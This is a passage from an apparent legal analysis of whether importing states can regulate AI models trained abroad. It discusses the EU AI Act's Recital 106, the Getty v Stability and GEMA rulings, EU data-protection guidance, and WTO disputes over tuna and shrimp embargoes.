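The Act's duty to notify the Commission can apply before training begins. A developer that plans to sell in the EU and has budgeted for 5 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, already knows that its model will pass the threshold of 10²⁵. The Commission can therefore learn of the model months before any European uses it. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, so the duty to manage systemic risk applies before launch.

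The public summary is less detailed than authors wanted. The Commission's template requires developers to name the main datasets they used and, for material they crawled themselves, to list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer. A large newspaper can probably find its domain on the list, but a novelist usually can't tell from it whether her book was in the data.

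These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's (2025) questions and answers on the Act. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

### Orders and fines

Only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, run its own evaluation of a model. It can then require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it.

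Fines can reach 3% of a developer's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, even if very little of its turnover came from Europe. The Commission can also fine a developer for ignoring a request for documents or giving misleading answers, including about a training run outside the EU.

The Commission first used these new powers in August 2026, when it sent requests for information. A request is a mild step, but it could start a case that ends in a fine. Requests also suit models trained abroad, because the Act gives the Commission no power to search a data centre in Virginia.

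A fine would not compensate anyone whose work the developer had used. An author who wants damages has to bring a copyright claim, which again raises the question of territoriality.

### Recital 106

EU laws begin with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the articles that follow. Recital 106 of the AI Act is aimed at providers that would train models in countries with weaker copyright rules to gain an advantage. Any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply with the Act's duty to have a copyright policy, "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts underpinning the training" take place. The stated reason is that no provider should gain an advantage in the EU market "by applying lower copyright standards than those provided in the Union".

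Suppose a Hungarian news site opts out of AI training in its robots.txt file. A developer in Lyon must leave the site's articles out of its dataset or buy a licence, while a competitor in Texas may be free to copy them under fair use. If both sell their models in France, the Texan company competes with more data or lower costs, which gives the Lyon company a reason to move its crawler to Texas. Requiring both to respect the opt-out removes that reason.

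This is a legislator's version of the market-access argument, and it is more about fairness between companies than fairness to authors. The Hungarian site benefits only because the Lyon developer would otherwise be at a disadvantage.

### Whether the duty follows the training abroad

João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar, doubts that Recital 106 can have this effect. In *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, a November 2024 blog post published by Wolters Kluwer, he notes that the EU's Court of Justice has held more than once that a recital cannot itself create rights or duties. The binding text, Article 53(1)(c), requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law but does not mention training abroad. Quintais concludes that the recital adds a rule to the article instead of only explaining it.

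Defenders of the recital reply that the binding text already contains the rule. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are established. Giuseppe Abbamonte, one of the writers Quintais answers, therefore calls the duty a "market entry requirement". Product safety law works the same way. A toy manufacturer in Vietnam must meet EU limits on lead paint to sell in Germany, and nobody thinks this extends German law to Vietnam. On this view, the recital stays within its proper role by only explaining what Articles 2 and 53 mean together.

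The defenders have the stronger argument. A foreign developer that sells a model in the EU without any copyright policy breaks Article 53(1)(c), and the Commission could show this without relying on the recital.

What the policy must contain is less clear. The Act requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but that law does not normally apply to copying in Texas. The EU's Rome II regulation determines which country's law governs a copyright claim. *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI* (Poesen, 2025) identifies the starting point under Article 8(1) of the regulation as the law of the country where the training and development took place. A developer that copies only in Texas therefore complies with EU copyright law by copying nothing in Europe, and its policy could say so in one sentence.

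Quintais thinks it would be odd to punish such a developer for not complying with EU copyright law when it had obeyed the copyright law that applied to it, and odder still to base the punishment on a recital in a law only loosely about copyright.

The policy required by Article 53(1)(c) can have real content even where EU copyright law does not apply. The article refers specifically to identifying and respecting opt-outs, which a developer can do from anywhere. A crawler in Texas can read a Hungarian site's robots.txt file as easily as one in Lyon. The article's purpose also supports applying it to models trained abroad. If a developer could satisfy it by moving its servers, the duty would have no effect on the companies that Recital 106 describes. EU courts generally prefer a reading that gives a provision some effect, and they may use recitals to interpret an article even though recitals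 are not binding.

The product-safety comparison also somewhat weakens Quintais's charge of oddness. States often refuse products that were lawfully made abroad, such as timber that has not had the heat treatment they require. But the comparison is imperfect, because lead paint and live worms are in the product when it arrives, while an ignored opt-out usually leaves nothing an inspector could find. This affects how well the rule works but does not make it impossible under EU law.

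### Stronger and weaker versions

Some defenders go further and argue that EU copyright law itself applies to the foreign copying. Stieper and Denger, two German scholars, conclude that the EU's copyright directives "acquire direct effect" on private companies outside the EU. Eleonora Rosati, a copyright professor, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. She argues that if copying abroad is functionally essential to a model that people use in the EU, it is part of a larger process with a European connection, so EU law can fairly govern it. Courts have sometimes treated an online infringement as occurring where its audience is, which gives her argument some support.

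Quintais replies that training a model and supplying it are separate acts, in law as well as in fact. EU copyright law has different rules for copying a work and for making it available to the public, and the AI Act likewise distinguishes training a model from placing it on the market. He seems right. Rosati's argument has no obvious limit, since nearly everything a developer does is functionally essential to the model it sells. Accepting it would also mean that a developer in Tokyo infringed EU copyright by doing something Japan's parliament deliberately allowed.

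Alexander Peukert, another German scholar, proposes a middle way, in which the copyright-policy duty applies if the developer scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU. Quintais thinks ordinary territoriality already leads to this result, because scraping a European website is a clear point of contact with EU territory. If so, our developer could escape the opt-out rule only by avoiding pages hosted in the EU as well as running its crawler in Texas. But the test gives odd results, since a Hungarian newspaper that rents a server in Virginia would lose the benefit of its opt-out and an American blog hosted in Frankfurt would gain that benefit.

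| Reading of the duty | What a developer that trains only in Texas must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU copyright law governs the training | Meet EU copyright rules in full, or face claims from authors | Conflicts with territoriality |
| The AI Act makes respect for opt-outs a condition of sale | Honour opt-outs, or face a fine from the Commission | Relies on a recital to settle what the article means |
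| The duty depends on where the website's server is | Honour opt-outs on sites hosted in the EU | Protection depends on the choice of web host |
| The duty covers only copying in the EU | Write a policy with little in it | Leaves the duty almost empty for foreign training |

The second reading is the most convincing. It fits the wording on opt-outs and the purpose of the recital, and it does not turn lawful copying in Texas into copyright infringement. Quintais himself accepts that violating the recital, even if it were binding, would breach only the AI Act. This is a serious limit for a novelist, who can complain to the Commission but can't sue under the Act. It also makes the rule easier to defend against objections about territoriality, because the EU is then regulating sales on its own territory.

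Neither side can be confident until a court rules. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, still described the clash as one of the most prominent open questions about the Act. Milejska (2026), in *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence*, found that it leaves developers outside the EU in legal uncertainty. In 2025, ActuIA's *The CSPLA launches a mission on the applicable law for AI models* reported that France's government considered the question unsettled enough to commission an inquiry into which law applies to models sold in the EU.

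Even on the second reading, the duty falls only on providers of general-purpose models, and organisations such as Common Crawl and LAION are not providers. If Common Crawl copies a page before its owner opts out, or ignores an opt-out, it does not breach the AI Act. A developer that later downloads the collection may have no practical way to find out which owners objected. Quintais finds it hard to see how the developer could make the opt-outs effective at that stage.

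### The code of practice

Developers can avoid part of this dispute by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Under the first draft, from November 2024, signatories would promise to supply a model in the EU only if it had complied with EU copyright law throughout its development. They would also check whether a supplier had respected opt-outs before contracting for its dataset. A company can commit to following EU standards in Texas even if EU law could not impose them there. Quintais calls this "voluntary extraterritoriality" and thinks it more promising than Recital 106.

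The final code of July 2025 is narrower. Its copyright chapter has five main commitments:

- to draw up a copyright policy, keep it up to date and put it into practice
- to collect only lawfully accessible material when crawling the web, without getting around paywalls or similar barriers
- to follow robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable opt-outs
- to reduce the risk that the model produces infringing outputs
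- to give rightsholders a contact point for complaints.

Signatories also keep their crawlers off websites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent, commercial-scale copyright infringers. The draft had referred to piracy lists from the places where developers were established, which could have included countries outside the EU.

The commitments on crawling cover crawlers that the developer runs or that others run for it, with no exception for servers abroad. A signatory that crawls from Texas therefore promises to respect the Hungarian site's opt-out. But the promise to check other people's datasets was dropped from the final version, so the gap around Common Crawl remains.

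The Act still binds a company that refuses to sign the Code of Practice, and the company has to show in some other way that it meets its duties under Article 53. The Commission would then have to defend its reading of Article 53(1)(c) without being able to cite a commitment from the company.

### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice's first case on generative AI could have clarified some of this, but its facts are poorly suited to doing so. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, runs a free news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Someone later asked Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, to summarise the article. Its answer described a pool 25 metres long and the public's worries about it, neither of which was in the article (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights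 in 2 ways*).

The publisher bases its claim on a special EU right for press publishers and told the Court that it does not claim copyright in the articles. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, called the reference "factually murky" and urged the judges to be cautious.

In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Szpunar advised the Court to reject the two questions about training as hypothetical. He discussed them anyway, but warned that his views on such matters would sometimes be provisional and that he might refine them in later cases.

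One of those matters is whether EU law can protect works against training carried out outside the EU. According to TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*, Szpunar had already asked Google at the hearing which country's law applied. Google answered that it was the law of Hungary, where the publisher sought protection, but that Hungarian law could not reach the place where the training happened. Each act would need its own analysis. On that view, the publisher may rely on Hungarian law, but that law does not govern the training if it took place abroad.

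Szpunar's discussion of foreign training cannot settle the law, because the judges can follow his advice without ruling on that point. Cornelißen notes in *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) that the Court often follows its advisers. When the opinion came out, the judges were only starting their deliberations and had set no date for a judgment. In *First Ever CJEU Case on Generative AI and Copyright* (Mondaq, 2025), a law firm wrote that it did not expect a ruling before 2027.

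He had less difficulty with Gemini's answers, concluding that the press publishers' right can apply to them without breaching the principle of territoriality. In his view, an answer infringes that right if the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for instance by evading a paywall, or if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that a reader no longer needs the original. Google would be responsible if such use were part of its business model or if it had failed to take suitable precautions.

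He also took a broad view of where copyright law applies online in an earlier case on television broadcasts. He suggested that a member state's copyright law might apply to a retransmission that people in the EU could watch, even though the original broadcast was meant for viewers elsewhere. The Court never ruled because the questions were withdrawn, according to The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*. Such a test would make it easier to act against a chatbot run from abroad, but it would help much less with training, because no one in Hungary can view the copies on a developer's private servers in Texas.

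The opinion clarifies the standard that Recital 106 would apply to models trained abroad. Szpunar reads the text and data mining exception as covering training if the developer has lawful access to the works and the rightsholder has not opted out. Lawful access rules out obvious pirate sites. For opt-outs, he accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended, a setting that lets a website refuse Google's AI training. Even a sentence in a site's terms of use might be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

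If the Court agrees, a developer in Texas could meet the EU standard without licensing most of what it copies. It would have to leave out pirated books and the sites that had opted out. That is a real burden, but a much smaller one than getting permission from every rights holder, so Recital 106 would be easier to defend as a condition of sale.

Szpunar refers publishers who want to know whether a developer respected their opt-out to the AI Act's public summary. This may not help Like Company much, because the summary lists only the top 10% of domains. The company's small site about Lake Balaton could easily fall outside that group, so its absence from the list would not show whether the developer had trained on it.

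A ruling that EU copyright law does not apply outside the EU would not end the AI Act's duty, because the case concerns the 2019 copyright directive and the Act's conditions for selling a model are separate. Such a ruling would defeat the strongest reading of Recital 106, under which authors can sue over training abroad, but the Commission could still argue that a developer must honour opt-outs to sell in the EU.

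### The Parliament's proposal and other countries

In 2026 the European Parliament called for models to be barred from the EU market if their training breaks EU copyright rules. This would replace the developer's duty to have a copyright policy with a test of what the developer did. The request suggests that the Parliament does not trust Recital 106 to achieve this, though it may simply want tougher enforcement. Only the Commission can propose such a law.

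The drafters would face the same problem that Article 53(1)(c) raises. Training in Texas does not normally break EU copyright rules, because those rules do not apply there. To make the law workable, the drafters would have to base it on whether the training would have infringed if the developer had done it in the EU. They would also have to choose a member state for the comparison, since national laws still differ in places, and decide what happens when one forbidden item turns up in a dataset of billions of items.

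Other governments have been more willing to copy the EU Act's reach abroad than its copyright standard. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. It requires large foreign companies to name a local representative, much as Article 54 of the EU Act does, but it does not require a copyright policy. California's law on training data applies to systems offered to Californians, wherever the developer is based, but requires only disclosure.

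The AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 goes further on copyright than the EU's rule. The Senate's text would require developers to publish a summary of the protected works they had used, let rightsholders forbid the use, and make commercial developers pay for it. Because developers would have to pay, it matters more than in the EU whether the duty depends on where the copying happens or where the model is sold. A developer could avoid paying by training in Texas if the duty applied only to copying in Brazil, but not if it applied to sale in Brazil.

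Japan's 2025 AI law, unlike the EU's, relies on cooperation and has no fines, and the country has kept its broad copyright exception. A developer that trains a model in Japan under that exception still needs a copyright policy if it sells the model in the EU.

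## Whether a model trained abroad can be an unlawful import

British law has no condition of sale like the one in the EU's AI Act. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London in January 2023, it relied largely on the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which forbids importing an "infringing copy" of a protected work. Getty argued that Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was such a copy even if its developers had trained it abroad and it contained none of Getty's photographs. If Getty is right, the Act already serves as a market-access rule on training, although it was passed before models of this kind existed.

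### The training claim

Getty began with a much bigger case, alleging that Stability had scraped millions of its photographs and copied them unlawfully to train Stable Diffusion. The model grew out of research at universities in Munich and Heidelberg. Stability, an English company, gave two of the researchers access to a cluster of Amazon computers outside the UK. The training images came from LAION-5B, an index of 5.85 billion links and captions. The developers downloaded the images to the cluster, whose chips made further temporary copies during training. Stability accepted that at least some of the images came from Getty's websites.

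The copying done in training could infringe British copyright only if it took place in Britain. In June 2025, shortly before closing arguments, Getty acknowledged that it had no evidence of this and dropped the claim. The High Court judge therefore made no finding on where the training happened (Smith, 2025, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*). According to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, she later had wording added to a court order to make clear that she had not ruled on this part of the case. The judgment does not deal with whether training on copyrighted pictures is lawful, although it is sometimes cited as approving it.

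Getty also dropped its claim about the model's outputs, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the examples in evidence. Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim, over old versions of the model that generated pictures with Getty-style watermarks. It has to pay 69.4% of Stability's legal costs, including almost £4.4 million as an interim payment, according to the lawyers Popple and Acton (2026).

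Getty can still sue in the United States, where it says the training took place. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that Getty has refiled its American case in the Northern District of California. That court will apply American law, including fair use.

### What the Act says about imports

Section 22 forbids importing an infringing copy into the UK, except for private and domestic use, if the importer knows or has reason to believe that it is one. Section 23 applies the same knowledge test to people who sell or distribute such a copy, or possess it in the course of a business. Lawyers call these acts secondary infringement because they involve copies that already exist.

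Under section 27, an article is an infringing copy if making it infringed copyright. Under section 27(3), an imported article is also an infringing copy if "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement". The court therefore has to decide whether making the article would have been lawful if it had happened in the UK.

A factory can legally press CDs in a country where copyright in the songs has expired. If a shop imports those CDs into Britain, where the songs are still protected, they are infringing copies because pressing them in Britain would have infringed copyright. Parliament long ago did something similar for CDs to what Recital 106 of the AI Act attempts for training. The parties in Getty's case disputed whether a file of model weights should be treated like an imported CD.

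| Step in Getty's argument | What the High Court decided |
|---|---|
| The weights are an "article", although they are not a physical object | Accepted |
| Downloading the weights to a computer in the UK imports them | Accepted, but using the model on a foreign server does not |
| Making the weights involved copying Getty's photographs, which would have infringed in the UK | Stability conceded that it used some photographs, but the judge held that training is not the "making" |
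| An article can be an infringing copy without ever having contained a copy | Rejected |
| Stability had reason to know the relevant facts | Accepted, in case Getty turns out to be right on the law |

Stability argued that an article must be tangible. Smith disagreed because the Act defines copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means". In 1988 that meant a disk or a tape, but British courts generally read statutes in light of later technology. If only physical objects counted, authors would lose this protection whenever someone dealt in copies electronically.

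The judge also found against Stability on knowledge. In June 2022, staff had discussed removing watermarks from the dataset, and they had anticipated a legal fight. One witness confirmed that he understood it was "problematic having Getty Images in the dataset".

### Why the weights were not an infringing copy

Getty argued that copying was part of making Stable Diffusion, because training had changed the model's weights by repeatedly exposing them to copies of Getty's photographs. It did not claim that the model contained the photographs. It relied on the wording of section 27, which concerns how an article was made and does not expressly require the article to contain a copy. Stability called this reading "exorbitant" and replied that an infringing copy must at least be a copy.

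Both sides relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case in which the judge held that a memory chip was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held pirated data. Getty cited the judge's remark that an article becomes infringing "because of the manner in which it is made". Smith gave more weight to the fact that the chip was infringing only while it held the data. In her view, an article need not keep a copy to infringe, but it must have contained one at some point, and Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained one.

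The technical evidence gave her limited support on this point. Stability's expert calculated that the full dataset would take up about 220 terabytes, while the first versions of the model were 3.44-gigabyte files, about 64,000 times smaller. The model therefore could not have stored all its training images, but it could have stored a few. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical versions of training images, probably because the same image occurs many times in the dataset. But Getty did not claim that the model had memorised any of its photographs, and nobody produced evidence that it had.

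Smith also read "making" narrowly. She held that making something intangible means producing the record that enters the country, in this case the file of weights, and does not include the training that determined their values. Saving that file would copy no photographs, whether it happened in London or Virginia. Even if an infringing copy need not contain a copy of the work, Getty still has to show that training is part of making the model.

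Getty's lawyers argued that the Act should stop people from copying abroad and importing the results. Smith answered that Parliament cannot have intended to cover a model that is not an infringing copy. This answer is unconvincing because the dispute was about whether the model was an infringing copy.

A better reason for her conclusion is how far Getty's reading could extend. Popple and Acton suggest that it might cover any article produced with the benefit of an infringing work, at any stage of the process. Suppose an engineer abroad designs a pump with pirated software, which the computer copies into its memory every time it runs. If designing the pump is part of making it, the imported pump could be an infringing copy of the software. Importers would be liable only if they knew about the piracy or had reason to suspect it, but it is still hard to believe that Parliament meant to give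 software companies a claim against pump importers. These consequences make Stability's case stronger than Getty's, even though the wording of section 27 supports Getty more than the judgment suggests.

### The appeal

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. She thought the appeal had "a real prospect of success" and that the point could have far-reaching effects on AI models and on software generally. Getty argues, among other things, that she ignored a clear definition in section 27, took the meaning of "copy" from another section, and looked only at the finished model and not at its development.

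The Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026. Pinsent Masons previewed the hearing in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The BPI, the trade body for British record companies, intervened on the problem of offshore training, and Stability replied that this was a matter for Parliament. Popple and Acton note that the court usually decides within a month or two of a hearing, which suggests a judgment around the turn of the year.

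Stability's reply reflects an established rule that judges may apply an old statute to new technology but may not fill gaps in it. Whether there is a gap depends on what section 27 means. If Getty's reading is right, the 1988 Act already covers offshore training, even though Parliament did not foresee it, and the court would only be applying the Act.

A win for Getty on the definition would not end the case. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of Gen AI* points out that the court would then have to decide whether making Stable Diffusion in Britain would have infringed copyright. That would require it to consider how British law treats training, a question that left the case when Getty dropped its main claim. Stability could also ask the court to hold that an article must be tangible after all. If the court agreed, Getty would lose on that ground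 instead.

Even a complete victory for Getty would not affect most chatbots. Stability offered some versions of its model through DreamStudio, a website that runs on servers outside the UK. Getty accepted that using DreamStudio imports nothing, since the weights never leave the foreign server. Its import argument would have let other copyright owners act in the UK only against AI platforms whose models people there can download, although Complete Music Update's *Judgement in Getty's UK lawsuit against Stability underscores growing gap* suggests that it would have covered platforms wherever they had trained. People have downloaded Stable Diffusion many times, perhaps millions, but a company that keeps its model's weights in Virginia and sells access to the model would be safe from an import claim.

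Getty's reading would therefore be a badly targeted way to protect authors from offshore training, because it would mostly affect developers that publish their weights and the British firms that use them. Section 23 covers possession in the course of a business, so a firm in Leeds that downloads a Chinese model to fine-tune it could infringe once it had reason to know how the developer trained the model. A competitor using an American model over the internet would not face this risk, even if both developers had copied the same novels.

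If Smith's ruling stands, a model that does not store copies cannot be an unlawful import. According to a comment published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the developer of such a model can "circumvent copyright protection in the UK" as long as it does the copying elsewhere. This is close to Rättzén's loophole, and an English judgment now supports it.

### When the model itself is a copy

A week after Smith's judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled in GEMA v OpenAI. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, showed that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, largely intact, when users simply asked for them. The court held that the model stored the lyrics and that storing them was itself copying. The EU's text and data mining exception did not protect OpenAI, because keeping a work in the weights goes beyond analysing it. OpenAI has said it intends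 to appeal.

The same court went further in GEMA v Suno, a case about an American company whose software generates songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), a report in a magazine for freelance journalists, relays a law firm's summary of the ruling. The court considered six compositions and found four kinds of infringement:

- copying the songs in the United States to train the model
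- copying them in Germany through memorisation in the model
- making them available to the public by offering the model
- copying them and communicating them to the public in the model's outputs.

The judges compared the model to a JPEG or an MP3. Both formats discard some of the original data, but an MP3 of a song is still considered a copy of it. They also considered research showing that people can extract training material from models. On this reasoning, it doesn't matter that the song exists in the weights only as numbers.

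The Munich ruling does not contradict the one in Getty's case as directly as The Freelance reports. GEMA proved that the songs could be extracted, while Getty never alleged that its photographs could be. Smith therefore decided the legal consequences for a model that contains no copy, whereas the Munich court was dealing with one that does. They might well disagree about whether a memorised work counts as a copy, but Getty's case did not require Smith to answer that.

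Memorisation changes what a copyright owner has to prove in the importing state. Getty's argument is that the model is unlawful because of how the developer trained it abroad, so the owner needs evidence of the training and a law that takes account of it. GEMA argues instead that the model is unlawful because it contains memorised works, which the owner can show the judge by entering a prompt. On that argument, it does not matter where the training took place or whether the local law allowed it, just as it does not matter whether a pirated CD came from a lawful factory.

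The two rulings could be combined. Smith accepted that weights are an article and that downloading them is importing them. If a British songwriter showed that a downloadable model reproduces her lyrics, and an English court agreed with the Munich court that this makes the model a copy, section 27(3) could apply without a broader reading of the word "copy". Popple and Acton expect that the question of stored copies will have to wait for another case. The songwriter's case would be stronger than Getty's, but it would not reach a model on a foreign server, where she would have to rely on the outputs.

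This approach protects only works that a model has memorised. Models are much more likely to memorise famous songs than obscure novels, because the songs recur more often in the training data. A developer that removes duplicates could train on 100,000 novels without a licence and sell a model from which nobody can recover any of them. GEMA's victories give developers a reason to prevent memorisation, which is cheaper than paying every author.

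The Munich court applied American law, not German copyright law, to the copying done in the United States to train the model. It held that it had jurisdiction over this claim, partly because of German rules on collecting societies. After some 30 pages on fair use, it found that the defence failed. The Freelance reports that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around restrictions on downloading.

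A developer therefore cannot assume that only an American judge will decide whether its American training was fair use. But a court that applies the law of the place of training cannot help an author if that law permits the copying, so a developer can still choose a friendlier law by training elsewhere. Had Suno trained in Singapore, the court would presumably have analyzed Singapore's exception instead of fair use, and might have reached a different result.

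### Models trained on personal data

Privacy regulators have had to decide whether people may use a model if its developer broke data protection law in training it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, gave an opinion on this at the Irish regulator's request.

Much depends on whether the finished model is anonymous. The Board said a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set and the likelihood of a user obtaining such data by accident are both insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. The Board then distinguished three situations.

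| Who uses the model, and what it contains | Effect of unlawful training |
|---|---|
| The company that trained it; personal data remain in the model | The regulator decides case by case whether the later use is unlawful too |
| Another company; personal data remain in the model | That company should have checked, as far as appropriate, that the developer had not trained the model unlawfully |
| Anyone; the model is anonymous | The unlawful training does not affect the use, though any new personal data still need lawful handling |

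An anonymous model roughly resembles Stable Diffusion in Getty's case. The developer may be fined for the training, but the model itself is lawful. A model that contains personal data resembles the one in GEMA's case, because the content that the law protects is still in it.

The Board's opinion places a duty on customers to ask how a model was trained, which copyright law does not. A French hospital that installs a Texan company's model should look into where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. How much it has to check depends on the risk to the people whose data are involved. Regulators can also order a company to delete an unlawfully trained model if milder measures would not be enough.

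Where EU law applies still matters for the hospital's check. EU data protection law covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It is arguable whether that includes a Texan developer that scrapes the web before it has any European customers. If it doesn't, the training did not break EU law, and the hospital has no breach to find. The hospital would still need its own legal basis for handling any personal data left in the weights, because it handles that data in France.

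In January 2025, Italy's regulator asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what personal data it collected and what it used to train its models. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator quickly ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The regulator did not have to prove anything about training in China, because DeepSeek's dealings with users in Italy were enough to justify the order.

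Two court decisions later that year may narrow the opinion's practical effect. In May 2025 a higher court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, accepting that the company had a legitimate interest in using them. If other courts agree, less training will count as unlawful. In September the EU's Court of Justice held that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each can identify the people concerned. A model could therefore contain personal data when held by a developer able to extract them, but not when held by an ordinary customer.

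### The British dispute over overseas training

British rights holders want Parliament to give them what Getty sought from the courts. Baroness Kidron's failed amendment would have done so. After losing in the High Court, Getty called on the government to help creators protect their works. The rights holders' best argument, which also underlies Recital 106, is that a developer that trains at home bears a cost that its competitor abroad avoids, though both sell to the same customers.

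Noam Shemtov, an intellectual property scholar at Queen Mary University of London, has argued against extending British law to overseas training. Doing so would raise the same territoriality objection as the EU's rule, but it would be more intrusive, because Britain's standard requires a licence for almost everything, while the EU's rule requires foreign developers to respect opt-outs.

There is also a practical objection to applying national copyright law to foreign training. A carmaker can fit different headlights for different markets, but a developer can't afford to train a separate leading model for each country it sells in. If many states applied their own laws, the strictest would in effect set the rule for everyone. Supporters of the market-access argument may see that as an advantage, but it is harder to defend when the strict country has few of the world's customers and its own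 government is unsure whether its rule is right.

In its March 2026 report on copyright and AI, the British government noted calls to cover overseas training but did not commit to legislation, because it wanted more evidence before changing copyright law at all. It has to settle the rules for training in Britain before it can decide what to require of models trained abroad, because a lighter condition for foreign models than for British ones would reward developers for leaving, and a stricter one would be hard to justify to other countries.

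## What world trade law allows an importing state to demand

A condition of sale for foreign models must also comply with the importing state's trade treaties. Nearly every country that might set one belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreements limit what members may demand of each other's products and services. Only governments can bring a case there, and a panel of trade specialists decides it. A ruling leaves the law in force, but a country that loses and keeps its rule may face tariffs or other retaliation from the winner. The agreements do not mention AI, and no WTO ruling has dealt with an AI rule, so the best evidence on the market-access argument's second premise comes from disputes about tuna, shrimp, seals and palm oil.

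### Like products, exceptions and the chapeau

The main agreement on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which dates from 1947 and became part of the WTO system in 1995. It forbids two kinds of discrimination. A member must treat a product from another member no worse than the like product from any other country, and must treat imports no worse than like products made at home. Article XI also forbids import bans and quotas.

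Products are "like" if they compete closely enough. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body looked at physical properties, uses, consumers' tastes and customs classification. How a product was made matters only if it affects one of these, for instance because buyers care about it. Two chatbots that answer equally well are therefore probably "like" products, even if only one developer paid for the books used in training. A rule that treats them differently can still be lawful, because the complaining country must also show that the rule leaves imports as a group worse off than like domestic products as a group.

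A country whose rule breaks one of these duties can defend it under Article XX, which lists acceptable aims, including protecting public morals, protecting human and animal life, conserving exhaustible natural resources, and securing compliance with domestic laws such as copyright law. For most of these aims, the rule must be "necessary". Judges weigh how important the aim is, how much the rule contributes to it, and how much it restricts trade, then ask whether a less restrictive rule would work as well.

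The last test comes from the opening words of Article XX, which trade lawyers call the chapeau. A rule with a good aim still fails if the importing country applies it in a way that causes "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", or uses it to disguise protectionism.

### The two tuna rulings

In the eastern Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, so fishing crews looked for dolphins and put a net around both. American law limited how many dolphins the US fleet could kill and banned tuna from countries whose fleets killed too many. Mexico's limit was 1.25 times the American rate for the same period, so Mexican crews could not know their limit while they were fishing. The GATT panel's report includes arguments from several other countries that joined Mexico's case as third parties. Thailand objected to the unpredictable limit. Canada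 pointed out that American boats could exceed their own limit and still sell their tuna at home.

The panel ruled against the United States in 1991. It held that the duty to treat imports like domestic goods concerns rules on products as such, and that killing dolphins does not change the tuna. The measure was therefore an import ban under Article XI. The panel found that the exceptions did not apply because they covered only animals and resources within the importing country's own jurisdiction, reasoning that otherwise any country could dictate conservation policy to the others. Venezuela had warned that accepting the ban would "create a vast loophole in the GATT" through which any nation could impose its own social or employment standards on its suppliers.

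A second panel reached the same result in 1994, in a case brought by the European Community and the Netherlands. The United States had also banned tuna from countries that bought it from embargoed fleets. According to SUNS (1994), a trade news service, the panel found that both embargoes violated Article XI and fell outside the exceptions. Unlike the first panel, it accepted that a country could in principle protect resources beyond its borders. But it rejected measures that could work only by making other governments change their policies.

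On that reasoning, hardly any condition on foreign training would be lawful. But neither ruling became binding, because under the old GATT procedure the losing country could block a report. Mexico shelved the first ruling. In July 1994 a long list of governments called for adopting the second, but the United States opposed it and the meeting took no action (Raghavan 1994, *Council Members for Adoption of Tuna Panel Ruling*). The WTO reversed the procedure a few months later, and a report now becomes binding unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Governments did not make a corresponding change to the rules on conservation. Knox's *Judicial Resolution of Trade/Environment Conflicts* describes how they kept signing trade agreements that ignored the critics' proposals and left the conflicts for others to resolve.

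### Shrimp and turtles

The first big test under the new procedure was an American ban on shrimp imports. Shrimp trawlers' nets can drown sea turtles, but a cheap trapdoor called a turtle excluder device lets the turtles escape. The United States required its own boats to use the device and banned wild shrimp from countries without a comparable programme. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained.

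The panel took a similar approach to the tuna rulings and held that a measure of this type threatened the whole trading system. In October 1998 the Appellate Body rejected that reasoning. It said that the measures Article XX is meant to excuse commonly make market access depend on the exporting country's policies, so ruling them all out would leave the exceptions with little use. It also found a sufficient connection between the United States and the turtles, because the species migrate through American waters. It did not decide whether Article XX has a territorial limit.

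A British rule on training data would have a connection to Britain, because British novelists compete with foreign models at home. The connection is weaker for American novels copied in America, which a general rule would also protect.

The United States still lost, because of the chapeau. The Appellate Body found four main faults:

- American officials demanded essentially the same programme as their own, whatever the conditions in the exporting country.
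- They turned away shrimp from boats that had used the device if the boats' home country lacked certification.
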